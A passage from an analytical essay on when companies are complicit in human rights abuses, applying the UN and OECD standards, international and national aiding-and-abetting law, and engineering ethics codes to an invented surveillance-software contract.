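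Ruggie and OHCHR have the better reading, because the commentary on Principle 13 counts omissions as activities. A bank that keeps lending after it hears of abuses has made its own decision. But their approach has a weakness that matters more for technology firms than for banks. OHCHR judges contribution by what the company did or failed to do, not by whether harm occurred, so a company that takes reasonable steps is in principle only linked to the harm and has not contributed to it. This is sensible for loans, which OHCHR does not regard as inherently problematic, but less convincing for a search tool. If the police use the tool to find a reporter, the firm has supplied the means, even if it repeatedly raised concerns beforehand.

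*Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017), a draft by the law firm Debevoise's Business Integrity Group, avoids this problem. It proposed that a company contributes to a specific harm when its activities materially increase the risk of that harm, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Knowledge is irrelevant under this definition because the standards do not assign legal fault. A deceived supplier could therefore contribute without being to blame, much as a careful driver who dents a parked car should still pay for the damage. However, the draft adds that a company that assists a legitimate activity does not necessarily contribute to harm that the activity could reasonably have avoided. The software firm would certainly cite this qualification, since the police could catch murderers without tracking reporters, but its critics would answer that the tool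 also assists the tracking.

### The OECD's threshold and guidance for technology companies

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which about fifty governments have adopted, use the same three categories. Both the 2011 and 2023 editions require a contribution to be substantial, meaning that it causes, facilitates or incentivises harm by someone else. Minor or trivial contributions do not count. The UN's principles contain no such threshold, but OHCHR expects the results to be similar, because help that has only a trivial effect does not make an abuse more likely.

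The threshold is useful to the company that sells the ministry its electricity, but of little use to the software firm, whose tool would find many people the police would otherwise have missed.

The OECD's 2018 guidance on due diligence explains how to judge whether a contribution is substantial. Its factors resemble Ruggie's, except that Ruggie considered the "quality of any mitigating steps", while the OECD considers how far a company's efforts actually reduced the harm or the risk of it. Under Ruggie's wording, a firm that made an excellent case to the ministry would do well even if the ministry ignored it. The OECD's wording would give the firm no credit for this, which seems preferable for a supplier that is still delivering the product.

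The 2023 edition also extended the OECD's expectations to the development, sale, licensing and use of technology. OHCHR had started its B-Tech project on the same subject in 2019, to apply the UN principles to technology companies. In papers published in 2020, the project advised companies to examine how customers will use their products, starting with the uses that could hurt people most, and to act on the findings when designing products and dealing with customers. A vendor should therefore investigate what its client does with a tool, as well as conditions in the factories that make its hardware.

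OHCHR's 2012 guide to the principles gives an example close to the invented case, in which a company contributes to harm by giving a government data about internet users that officials use to trace and prosecute dissidents. The example fits the phone companies that supply the ministry's location records even better than it fits the software firm.

### Classifying the ministry's contract

The table applies Ruggie's and OHCHR's approach to the software firm before and after the report about the 300 searches comes out.

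| Timing | What the firm does | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | Checks the ministry properly and limits use in the contract | Directly linked, if misuse occurs |
| Before the report | Signs without checks that would have revealed the danger | Contributing |
| After the report | Gets an independent judge to approve searches, though a few wrongful ones slip through | Directly linked |
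| After the report | Complains to the ministry, which changes nothing | Moving from linked to contributing |
| After the report | Keeps sending updates and says nothing | Contributing |

The report raises the directors' estimate of the chance of misuse from 20% to 75%, although the tool itself has not changed. From then on, they are choosing to stay silent. Under the Debevoise definition, the firm may have been contributing to the harm since the first wrongful search. There is a good case for that view on remedy, because a reporter the police jailed the month before the report was published needs a lawyer as much as one they jailed the month after.

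The fourth row is the difficult one, because neither Ruggie nor OHCHR sets a deadline. The United Nations commentary says only that the more severe the abuse, the more quickly the company needs to see change. If the report is accurate, the police make 25 wrongful searches a month, or 150 during six months of correspondence. Allowing for the 25% chance that there is no misuse, the directors should expect about 112. That seems far too many for a firm that could have suspended its updates while it asked questions. A few weeks to investigate and get an answer would be easier to defend.

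### Norway's oil fund

Investors use related tests to decide which companies to own. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, invests in more than 7,000 companies. Since 2004, a Council on Ethics has assessed whether there is an unacceptable risk that a company contributes to or is responsible for serious breaches of ethical standards. For two decades, the council could recommend that the fund exclude such a company or place it under observation.

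The test concerns future risk, so the council treats past abuses as evidence of what may happen next and need not prove a case as a prosecutor would. In December 2022, on the council's advice, the fund's manager, Norges Bank, excluded Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance company, because of the risk that it was contributing to serious human rights violations. An estimated 75% chance that police will use a tool against journalists would probably also be unacceptable, even if nobody could identify a single instance of such use. But the test has no equivalent of the "directly linked" category, so a company that had done enough to avoid contributing might stay in the fund. LO (2026), Norway's trade union confederation, also found that the fund's framework differed in places from the UN and OECD standards.

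The future of these rules is now uncertain. In August 2025 Norges Bank excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar over Israel's use of the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property, and the American government objected. In October the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, argued that the rules had to change if the fund was to remain a financial investor. In November, IPE reported, parliament voted to suspend the council's recommendations and asked for a review.

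According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the council still passes information about companies to Norges Bank under the old criteria but no longer advises on exclusion. *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* adds that the council intends to apply the same threshold as before but will not publish its risk assessments. Other investors, and suppliers in the same trade, therefore lose a detailed public account of what meets that threshold.

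The review committee reported on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises its main proposals. The council would continue to assess risk, while Norges Bank would choose the response and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The fund could also invest in some makers of nuclear weapons based in countries allied with Norway. News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports an angry response to the nuclear proposal. Amnesty International's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warns of weaker independent oversight and less transparency. The finance ministry has said it will hold a public consultation and then take the matter to parliament. The temporary rules apply until a new framework is in place.

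Trying to influence a company before selling its shares is consistent with Principle 19, and a shareholder who sells loses its vote. The concern is who decides when influence has failed, because an investment manager has reasons to keep a profitable holding. Without a published assessment, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the manager is giving influence time to work or doing nothing.

### A complaint about spyware in Bahrain

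Each government that adopts the OECD Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints against companies and offers mediation. In February 2013 Privacy International, ECCHR and other groups complained to the British office about Gamma International, a British company. Gamma sold FinFisher, a program that lets its operator secretly read a target's files and messages. Bahraini activists had received emails carrying the program, and the groups accused Gamma of supplying it to Bahrain's government.

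The office published its findings two years later. It could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, so it did not uphold the claim that the company was involved in the spying. It did find that Gamma had breached the guidelines by having no human rights policy and not carrying out proper due diligence, and it criticised the company's poor cooperation. It recommended that Gamma correct these failings, but found no progress in a 2016 follow-up statement. Gamma paid no fine and the activists received no compensation.

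The outcome shows how much a complaint can depend on records that only the supplier and its client hold. Gamma could withhold information about its customers because the office had no power to demand it. But it was easy to prove that Gamma had no policy, and Gamma was at fault for that regardless of who had sent the emails. The software firm should expect the same treatment. If it cannot show what checks it made before signing, a complainant could win on that point without learning whom the police searched for.

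### Companies and the occupied Palestinian territory

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, applied the standards to a whole economy. In *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (2025), she named dozens of companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Volvo and Microsoft. She also named Norway's sovereign wealth fund as an investor.

Albanese argued that ordinary due diligence, in which a company looks for abuses and uses its leverage to reduce them, was no longer enough. The International Court of Justice had advised in July 2024 that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, and Albanese believed that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. She concluded that companies should withdraw from dealings connected with either, and that executives who continued them could be prosecuted.

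Israel's mission in Geneva called Francesca Albanese's findings legally groundless and defamatory. The United States imposed sanctions on her in July 2025, and its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused her of sending threatening letters to American companies. Lockheed Martin said foreign military sales were transactions between governments. Volvo said she had relied on incomplete and partly incorrect information, and that it had limited control over machines that change owners many times. Palantir had earlier denied any connection to Lavender, an Israeli database of suspected militants.

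Lockheed Martin's answer does not meet the UN standard, under which a company remains responsible for its own part even when governments arrange the sale. Volvo's answer is reasonable for a third-hand digger, but much weaker for a machine that an authorised dealer still services. A denial like Palantir's disputes the facts, and the contracts and technical records that could settle the dispute are mostly secret. The sanctions do not affect whether any of her findings are true.

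The breadth of Albanese's conclusion is also a problem. A maker of fighter jets, a website that lists holiday homes in settlements and a fund that owns shares in both are involved to very different degrees, and the UN principles would normally expect different things of them. Albanese would reply that leverage is for improving a client's conduct, and that a project that is unlawful as a whole can only be ended. This is persuasive for a company that builds settlements, because building them differently would not make them lawful. It is less persuasive for a company whose general product is used by both the Israeli army and Israeli hospitals, because the company might be able to stop supplying the army and still supply the hospitals.

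### What the standards can compel

Neither the UN principles nor the OECD Guidelines create legal liability by themselves. A National Contact Point cannot make a company attend mediation, open its files or pay anyone, though Canada's can recommend that the government withdraw trade support from a company that refuses to take part. Norges Bank can sell its shares in a company, but another investor will buy them. If a company denies that it contributed to a harm, OHCHR expects it to cooperate in good faith with the investigation, but not to provide a remedy until a court or another binding process orders one. A company can therefore delay payment for years by disputing whether it contributed to the harm.

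Some governments have turned parts of the standards into law. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious human rights abuses, and people can sue companies that fail to do so. The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024 and has since narrowed it to very large companies. On the customer side, the directive covers the distribution, transport and storage of a company's products, but not what clients do with them. A large software company might therefore be responsible under EU law for working conditions at a hardware supplier, but not for the searches a ministry runs with its software.

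The Dutch peace organisation PAX and the British group Privacy International want binding international rules for technology companies that supply armed forces. Their *When algorithms go to war* (2026) argues that companies have abandoned their own ethical limits, as Google did when it dropped its pledge on weapons. Voluntary pledges are weak protection because companies can withdraw them, but binding rules would still need a way to obtain evidence from secret contracts. Otherwise, complainants would face the same obstacle as the Bahraini activists.

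Another criticism, made by Wodajo and Ebert (2021) in *Reimagining Corporate Responsibility for Structural (In)justice in the Digital Ecosystem*, is that the standards focus on separate events and tell companies only to avoid harm. Many digital injustices result from the combined actions of several organizations. For example, a phone company, a credit agency and a police database might each put people from one district at a slight disadvantage, and together shut them out of jobs and housing. Drawing on African ethics of duty, Wodajo and Ebert argue that everyone who takes part in such a system should help to improve it, in proportion to their power, and that the victims should define what counts as improvement. They propose this duty as a supplement to ordinary liability. Their proposal offers little guidance on how much each company should do, but it gives a supplier a reason to act when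 no one can trace a particular injury to its product.

The UN's advice sounds less voluntary for the most serious abuses. Under Principle 23, a company that might cause or contribute to gross abuses should handle that possibility as a matter of legal compliance in every country where it works, because courts in a growing number of countries may be able to hold them, or their directors and staff, liable.

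## Checking the law on aiding another's wrong

Principle 23 advises companies to treat gross abuses as a legal risk. The main risk is liability for aiding and abetting, the legal form of complicity in a crime or civil wrong. Once a court is satisfied that the wrong occurred, it considers whether the accused's help made enough difference to count and what the accused's state of mind was. Courts disagree about the state of mind required. Some apply a knowledge test, which requires only that the accused knew the help would serve the wrong, while others apply a purpose test, which requires that the accused meant to further it. Most suppliers want only their fee, so the same facts can satisfy the knowledge test but not the purpose test.

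### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch of supplying Zyklon B to Auschwitz. It also tried his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and Joachim Drosihn, the senior gassing technician at his firm, Tesch & Stabenow. The SS had a legitimate use for the insecticide, which was to kill the lice that spread typhus in the camps. The court's legal adviser told the judges that they had to be sure of three facts: that the SS had killed people from Allied countries with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. He did not tell them to look for evidence that anyone at the firm wanted prisoners to die.

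The most damaging evidence against Tesch came from a former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, who said he had seen a report of a business trip in the firm's files. According to Sehm, army officers had told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and Tesch had suggested gassing people as his firm gassed vermin. Tesch denied it. The prosecution had no similar evidence against Weinbacher, so it asked the judges to infer what he knew from how the firm worked. Tesch travelled for much of the year, and Weinbacher ran the business in his absence with full authority. The judges convicted both men, and the British hanged them that May.

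The court acquitted Drosihn, the technician. The legal adviser had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew about how the gas was used, unless he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries to Auschwitz. The court gave no written reasons, so lawyers must infer its test from this advice. The acquittal makes most sense as a finding about assistance, since Drosihn serviced equipment and had no part in selling the gas. That reasoning would not help an engineer at the invented software firm much, because she builds the tool that the police use, even if she also has no say over the contract.

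### How much help is enough

To convict someone of aiding a crime, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required the help to have had a substantial effect on the crime, even if the crime would have happened without it. Some of its judgments also described the help as "specifically directed" at the crime. For years this phrase had little effect on outcomes, but in February 2013 the tribunal's appeals judges used it to acquit Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff whom the trial judges had sentenced to 27 years in prison. He had sent weapons, fuel and officers to the Bosnian Serb army, which committed atrocities in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. The appeals judges reasoned that this army was also fighting a war, which is not in itself a crime, and that the prosecution had not shown that Perišić directed his aid at the crimes rather than the general war effort.

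This rule would have helped anyone who sells dual-use products. The software firm could say that it directed its tool at a police force that mostly looks for murderers. But that September, the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone declined to follow the rule when they upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia who had helped to arm rebels in Sierra Leone. In January 2014, a different panel of appeals judges at the Yugoslav tribunal also rejected it.

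The judges in Perišić's case were reasonably concerned that few countries could lawfully arm an ally if supplying any army whose soldiers commit crimes were itself a crime. But the other requirements already deal with much of this problem, because a supplier is not guilty if the help has only a slight effect on the crimes or if the supplier does not know about them. The rule mainly protected people who gave substantial help and knew it was contributing to crimes.

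### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test for state of mind than the earlier tribunals did. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", including by providing the means. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, the court's judges held that under this provision the helper must aim to make the offence easier, and that knowing the conduct will help is not enough. Unlike the earlier tribunals, they did not require the help to be substantial.

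Lawyers still disagree about what "purpose" covers. On a narrow reading, Tesch might have been acquitted, since his purpose was presumably to sell gas. On a broader reading, someone who ships gas knowing it will be used to kill people intends to provide the means of killing, even if he does it for profit. The broader reading is attractive in Tesch's case because he had no reason to think the extra gas was for anything else, but it is harder to apply to a tool with many uses.

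Prosecutors can also use Article 25(3)(d), under which someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose can be guilty if they know that the group intends to commit it. In 2014 the court used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. A company director who supplies a police unit set up to persecute people could be at risk in the same way, even if they don't want the persecution.

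### Talisman and IBM

American courts developed their own version of the argument under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". Victims of human rights abuses began using it in earnest in 1980, and later sued companies accused of helping governments commit them.

One of these companies was Talisman Energy, a Canadian firm with a share in an oil consortium in Sudan during the country's civil war. Sudanese claimants said that the army had killed people and driven others out to clear land for oil. They accused Talisman of helping by building roads, improving airstrips that military aircraft used and paying royalties to the government. In 2009 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for the company. It held that the claimants had to show that Talisman acted with the purpose of assisting the abuses,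 and it found too little evidence of that. Oil companies build roads and airstrips wherever they work in remote places.

The judges worried that under a knowledge test, private lawsuits could act as a trade embargo on any country with an abusive government. This is a fair objection to holding a company liable merely for doing business there. It is a less convincing argument for a purpose test, because a court can also screen out ordinary business by requiring proof of a substantial and specific contribution.

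The 2015 ruling in the apartheid suit against IBM shows what a purpose test can excuse. Black South Africans alleged that IBM had designed identity-document technology that helped the apartheid government strip them of their citizenship and assign them to so-called homelands. The same appeals court accepted that they had alleged relevant design work in the United States, but it dismissed the claim because the complaint did not plausibly suggest that IBM's purpose was to take away anyone's citizenship. IBM may well have had no such purpose, but if the allegations were true, it had customised a system for one of apartheid's central policies, and the system would have been just as useful to the government whether or not IBM cared about the result.

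The federal appeals court on the West Coast took the other side in the Falun Gong practitioners' suit against Cisco. The judges considered it enough to give "essential technical assistance" with awareness that torture and other abuses were "substantially likely to take place", according to a passage that the claimants' lawyers quote in Human Rights Law Foundation's *Current Cases*. Cisco asked the Supreme Court to decide whether "mere knowledge rather than purpose" was sufficient, which could have settled the disagreement. The Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the case, but the order reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) limited it to other questions.

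### Cisco v. Doe

The Chinese Communist Party outlawed Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999. The claimants' allegations appear most fully in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). They say the party wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to track practitioners online, but that Chinese engineers did not yet know how to build it. Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, allegedly campaigned for the work. Its chief executive met China's president, and in its Chinese marketing material the company promised to adapt the system to the party's aims, including the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong. Cisco allegedly called practitioners "viruses" in internal files.

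According to the complaint, Cisco's engineers in California then designed a system that identified practitioners from patterns in their internet use, and later upgraded and expanded it. Chinese officials allegedly used information from the system, including facts about people's relatives, while torturing practitioners to make them renounce their beliefs.

No court has tried these allegations. A judge dismissed the suit in 2014, three years after the claimants filed it, and the higher courts had to assume that the complaint was true. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco, describes the company's conduct as lawful sales of networking hardware and software to Chinese police, permitted by American export rules. That would answer a complaint about standard equipment, but not the claim that Cisco designed a system for finding members of one religious group, and an export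 permit reveals little about what the seller knew. If the claimants could prove their allegations about the marketing, they would have a good argument even under a purpose test.

#### What the Supreme Court decided

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026) reports that the justices divided 6–3 on the Alien Tort Statute and 8–1 on the Torture Victim Protection Act.

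Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the 1789 statute lets courts hear certain cases but does not give victims a right to sue. *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) had left judges a narrow power to create such rights. The majority ended that power, reasoning that creating rights to sue is a job for Congress and that these suits affect foreign policy. Even a claim against an American company, Barrett wrote, requires a judge to examine what a foreign government did. Because there was no right to sue over the abuses themselves, there could be none for aiding and abetting them. The majority left alone three claims listed by the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

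Sotomayor, joined on this point by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She saw little danger to foreign relations in this case, because the president's administration and Congress had both condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not asked the court to dismiss the suit. She added that the courts had not been overrun, citing a study that found only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 had succeeded. The dissent seems right that judges could have dealt with diplomatic problems case by case. But the majority's second reason would apply even if no government objected to the suit.

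The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does create a right to sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. One claimant, an American citizen, had sued two Cisco executives under it. The majority held that "subjects" does not cover people who merely aid a torturer, though it may cover someone who orders torture. Jackson and Kagan agreed with that result, but not with any suggestion that Congress must use the words "aid" and "abet" to impose liability for aiding. Sotomayor alone would have let the claim continue. She thought a company that equips a torture chamber has, in the ordinary sense of the word, "subjected" the people inside it to torture.

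The court decided who may sue and on what legal basis. It made no finding on whether Cisco helped China to persecute anyone, so the ruling does not prove that Cisco did nothing wrong, and Sotomayor's account of the allegations is not a finding of fact. Cisco did not dispute before the justices that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting, or that it covers the abuses in the complaint.

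#### After the ruling

The case continues because the claimants also sued under state law for assault, battery and false imprisonment. They now argue the 1789 statute still allows a federal court to hear those claims. Cisco replies that they raised the argument too late and that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear such claims on this basis. Both sides filed briefs on 2 September, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief supporting the claimants. The blog points out that the Supreme Court discussed only rights that judges had created under federal law. If Cisco wins this point too, the claimants would have to try a state court, fifteen years after they first sued.

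Congress could also pass a law that lets victims sue companies for aiding torture, much as it did for victims of terrorism in 2016. Claimants must still prove a lot under the 2016 law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man whom an Islamic State gunman killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued several social media companies because the group had used their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that an aider must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong, and that running a platform open to everyone did not meet that standard, even though the companies knew that some of their users supported the group. A supplier that adapts its product to a violent client's needs could not rely on the case so easily, because the social media companies were offering something close to neutral business assistance.

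### The Abu Ghraib verdict

The ruling in Cisco's favour soon undid the most important American verdict against a contractor. CACI, a Virginia company, supplied interrogators to the US military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where guards photographed one another abusing prisoners in 2003. Former prisoners sued in 2008. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) recounts that the courts reduced their 20 claims to two: conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. In November 2024 a jury found the company liable on both and awarded three men $14 million each, including $11 million in punitive damages.

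Conspiracy differs from aiding and abetting because it requires an agreement. The jury in effect found CACI to be a partner in the abuse, so the three men could win without proving that a CACI interrogator had personally tortured them.

In *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict against CACI by two votes to one on 12 March, then reversed itself on 28 August, explaining that the Supreme Court had removed the legal basis for the claims. The plaintiffs had tried to save their case by comparing it to piracy, one of Blackstone's three offences, arguing that CACI had acted cruelly, for profit and beyond the reach of any foreign government. The appeals judges had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). Judge Marvin Quattlebaum rejected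 the comparison in a separate opinion because piracy is robbery at sea.

On 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to their lawyers' statement, Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). They argue that their case is among the few the June ruling still permits. Quattlebaum's reading of piracy seems more natural, so their chances are probably poor. But the appeals court did not find that the jury had misjudged the evidence, and the jury's findings still matter more to the question of whether CACI shares moral responsibility for the abuse than the reason the men lost their award.

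### Lafarge and the French knowledge standard

French criminal courts have taken a different approach. Lafarge, a French cement maker, kept its factory in northern Syria running during the civil war by paying armed groups through intermediaries. In 2022 Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about $778 million. They admitted paying the equivalent of nearly $6 million to Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front, which let trucks and employees through their checkpoints.

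In France, investigators also examined whether Lafarge had been complicit in crimes against humanity. The company argued that it had wanted only to keep making cement. In September 2021 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, held that this was no defence. Anyone who knows that others are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity, and gives help that makes those crimes easier, is an accomplice even without sharing their plan or belonging to their organisation. The judges added that many accomplices would otherwise go unpunished.

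The Lafarge ruling looks like the opposite of the Talisman ruling, but it may be narrower than it seems. It concerned payments of several million dollars to Islamic State, an organisation whose purpose was wholly criminal, so the money was bound to serve its crimes. A ministry spends most of its time on other things. A French prosecutor would therefore have more to prove against the software firm than against Lafarge, particularly about what the firm knew its tool was doing.

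The crimes against humanity accusation has not yet gone to trial. A separate trial of Lafarge and eight other defendants for financing terrorism opened in Paris on 4 November 2025, according to Breizh-Info's *Lafarge en Syrie* (2026). The law firm Gide, in the title of its analysis *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), calls the judgment a hardening of the criminal risk for international groups and their executives. Financing terrorism is easier to prove than complicity in a massacre because the offence is knowingly providing the money, so a prosecutor need not connect a payment to a particular killing.

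### Lundin Oil

A Swedish criminal court will rule on facts much like those in the Talisman suit. Lundin Oil, a Swedish company, explored for oil in a neighbouring part of Sudan during the same war. In 2021 Swedish prosecutors charged its chairman, Ian Lundin, and Alexandre Schneiter, who later became chief executive, with complicity in grave war crimes between 1999 and 2003. They allege that the company asked the government to make the army responsible for security around its operations, although the two men understood that the army and allied militias would have to take the area by force. The prosecutors say soldiers and militiamen then bombed villages, shot civilians and burned crops. Both men deny the charges.

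In Swedish law, intent includes indifference, where a person recognises a risk and would go ahead even if the harm were certain. The prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that the two executives wanted villagers to die. The two sides disagree about more basic facts, such as what the company asked for and who attacked whom.

The trial began in Stockholm in September 2023. The court postponed its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because the judges had not finished writing it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). Per E Samuelson, a defence lawyer, expects a complete acquittal and calls any other result unthinkable (Johansson, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026). A conviction would warn executives who ask a violent government for protection. If the judges acquit, their reasons will need careful reading,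 because they might reject the prosecutors' account of the facts without saying anything new about complicity.

### The software firm under each test

Suppose the invented firm signs its contract after reading the report, charges a flat fee and does not want anyone to search for journalists. Suppose also that the police use the tool to find organisers across the country and then torture them, which is serious enough for international criminal law to apply. The table shows roughly how the firm's directors, or the firm itself in a civil case, would fare.

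| Test | Help required | State of mind required | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslav and Sierra Leone tribunals | Substantial effect on the crime | Knowledge | Serious risk |
| Perišić ruling, since rejected | Substantial, and specifically directed at the crime | Knowledge | Probably safe, as the tool serves all police work |
| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c) | Any real help | Purpose of facilitating the crime | Probably safe |
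| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(d) | Contribution to a group's crime | Knowledge of the group's intention | Some risk, if one police unit plans the abuse |
| Talisman | Substantial | Purpose of assisting the abuse | Safe, and few victims could now sue |
| French Court of Cassation | Help that makes the crime easier | Knowledge | Some risk, though the ministry is not wholly criminal |

Much depends on whether the directors' 75% estimate of misuse counts as knowledge. It would probably satisfy judges who ask whether abuse was substantially likely. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter. It requires awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which judges at the International Criminal Court have read as close to certainty. But if the first arrests confirm the report and the firm keeps updating the tool, the directors could no longer rely on their doubt, because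 the likelihood of misuse would be much nearer to 100%. Refusing to read about the arrests would be wilful blindness, which many courts treat much like knowledge.

If the police only monitored organisers and never detained them, most of these tests would not apply, because surveillance alone is rarely an international crime. The firm might then face only export rules, privacy law or a civil claim in an ordinary court.

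### Why legal and moral complicity come apart

A supplier can be morally complicit without being legally liable, sometimes for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Falun Gong practitioners lost their main claims against Cisco because Congress had not given them a right to sue, and other victims lose because a time limit has passed or the court cannot try companies. In other cases, the law deliberately sets a higher standard than morality does. Criminal courts imprison people, so they are right to require proof beyond reasonable doubt and usually to spare those who were merely careless. A board that refuses to sell a search tool loses only a contract, so it would be strange for the directors to need the same degree of proof before refusing. A firm that never looked up its client may therefore not be criminally liable but still deserve much of the blame.

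Drosihn's acquittal raises a similar problem. If he did know what the gas was for, the court may have been right not to hang a technician who could not stop the deliveries. But he could presumably have looked for other work, and most people would think less of him for staying.

The law can also condemn help that is morally right. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, Americans who sheltered people escaping from slavery could go to prison for six months. They knowingly and purposely aided what was legally a wrong, so they would have failed every test in the table. But moral complicity requires the principal to be doing something wrong, and escaping from slavery is not wrong.

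The Humanitarian Law Project, an American group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. In 2010 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this training could be a crime under the material-support law to which Lafarge later pleaded guilty. The trainers could be guilty if they knew whom they were teaching, even if they wanted the violence to end. The majority feared that such training would give the organisation legitimacy and free its resources for attacks. That fear may have been reasonable, but a trainer who persuaded fighters to use petitions instead of bombs would have had no legal defence, despite having a strong moral one.

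## Checking what professional codes ask of individuals

The law on complicity deals mostly with companies and the people who run them. An engineer who builds the ministry's tool, or a consultant who advises the police on whom to search for, may belong to a professional society with a code of ethics. Such a code can demand more than criminal law does, because the penalty for breaking it is usually expulsion from the society rather than prison. For the same reason, an employer who wants the work done can often ignore it.

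### Four codes

The codes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) and IEEE, an international engineering society, cover computing. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) writes its code for engineers in the United States, and the Institute of Management Consultants (IMC USA) writes its code for its members and the consultants it certifies.

| Code | Main duty | Reporting and refusing | Whom it binds | Sanctions |
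|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Avoid harm, and justify any harm that a system is meant to do | Report risks, and blow the whistle if necessary when leaders do not act; use one's own ethical judgement about whether to take an assignment | Members, though it addresses everyone in computing | Admonishment, bans from conferences or publishing, suspension, expulsion |
| IEEE | Put the public's safety, health and welfare first | Promptly disclose dangers to the public | Members | Censure, loss of a senior grade, suspension, expulsion |
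| NSPE | Put the public's safety, health and welfare first | Notify the client and the proper authority if overruled when life or property is in danger; withdraw if the client insists on substandard plans | Individual engineers, not firms | None in the code, though state boards can take away a licence |
| IMC USA | Serve clients with integrity, competence and independence | Report wrongdoing within the scope of the job; offer to withdraw if one's integrity may suffer | Members and certified consultants | Censure, loss of certification, expulsion |

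The ACM code gives the most support to an engineer who objects to the ministry's tool. It advises special care when merging collections of personal data, as the tool does, and adds that where misuse is predictable "the best option may be to not implement the system". But it doesn't forbid any particular kind of work. Even if a system is designed to do harm, its makers only have to ensure that the harm is ethically justified and as small as possible. In a classroom exercise from ACM's booklet, Pat is writing the guidance system for a bomb that destroys missile sites and sees no need for accurate aim because the blast is so large. Students have to search the code for people Pat has overlooked and for other constraints, and a pacifist and a weapons engineer could both conclude that the code supports them.

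Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision of the code, was blunter. He said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that people should ask themselves whether to "facilitate things that are bad for society", and that under the code they should not. Supporters and opponents of the ministry's contract would both agree with him, but they disagree about whether a tool that helps to catch murderers and jail reporters is bad for society.

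NSPE's code has the firmest duty to report, but that duty covers fewer situations. The society's ethics board published an opinion on an engineer at a defence company who kept complaining that a subcontractor's work was late and too expensive. His managers put him on three months' probation and threatened to dismiss him. The board decided that he had a right to keep complaining or to go to the authorities, but no duty to do so, because the case did not involve a danger to the public. It warned that engineers who blow the whistle may lose their jobs.

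By this reasoning, an engineer at the software firm would have a duty to report once she learned that the police were beating people they had found with the tool. Her duty is less clear if the police only use it to watch organisers. The public's "welfare" could include privacy and a free press, but the board was reluctant to base a duty on welfare alone. The code also assumes there is a proper authority to notify, but here the wrongdoer is a government ministry, so she would do better to approach the export regulator in the firm's own country.

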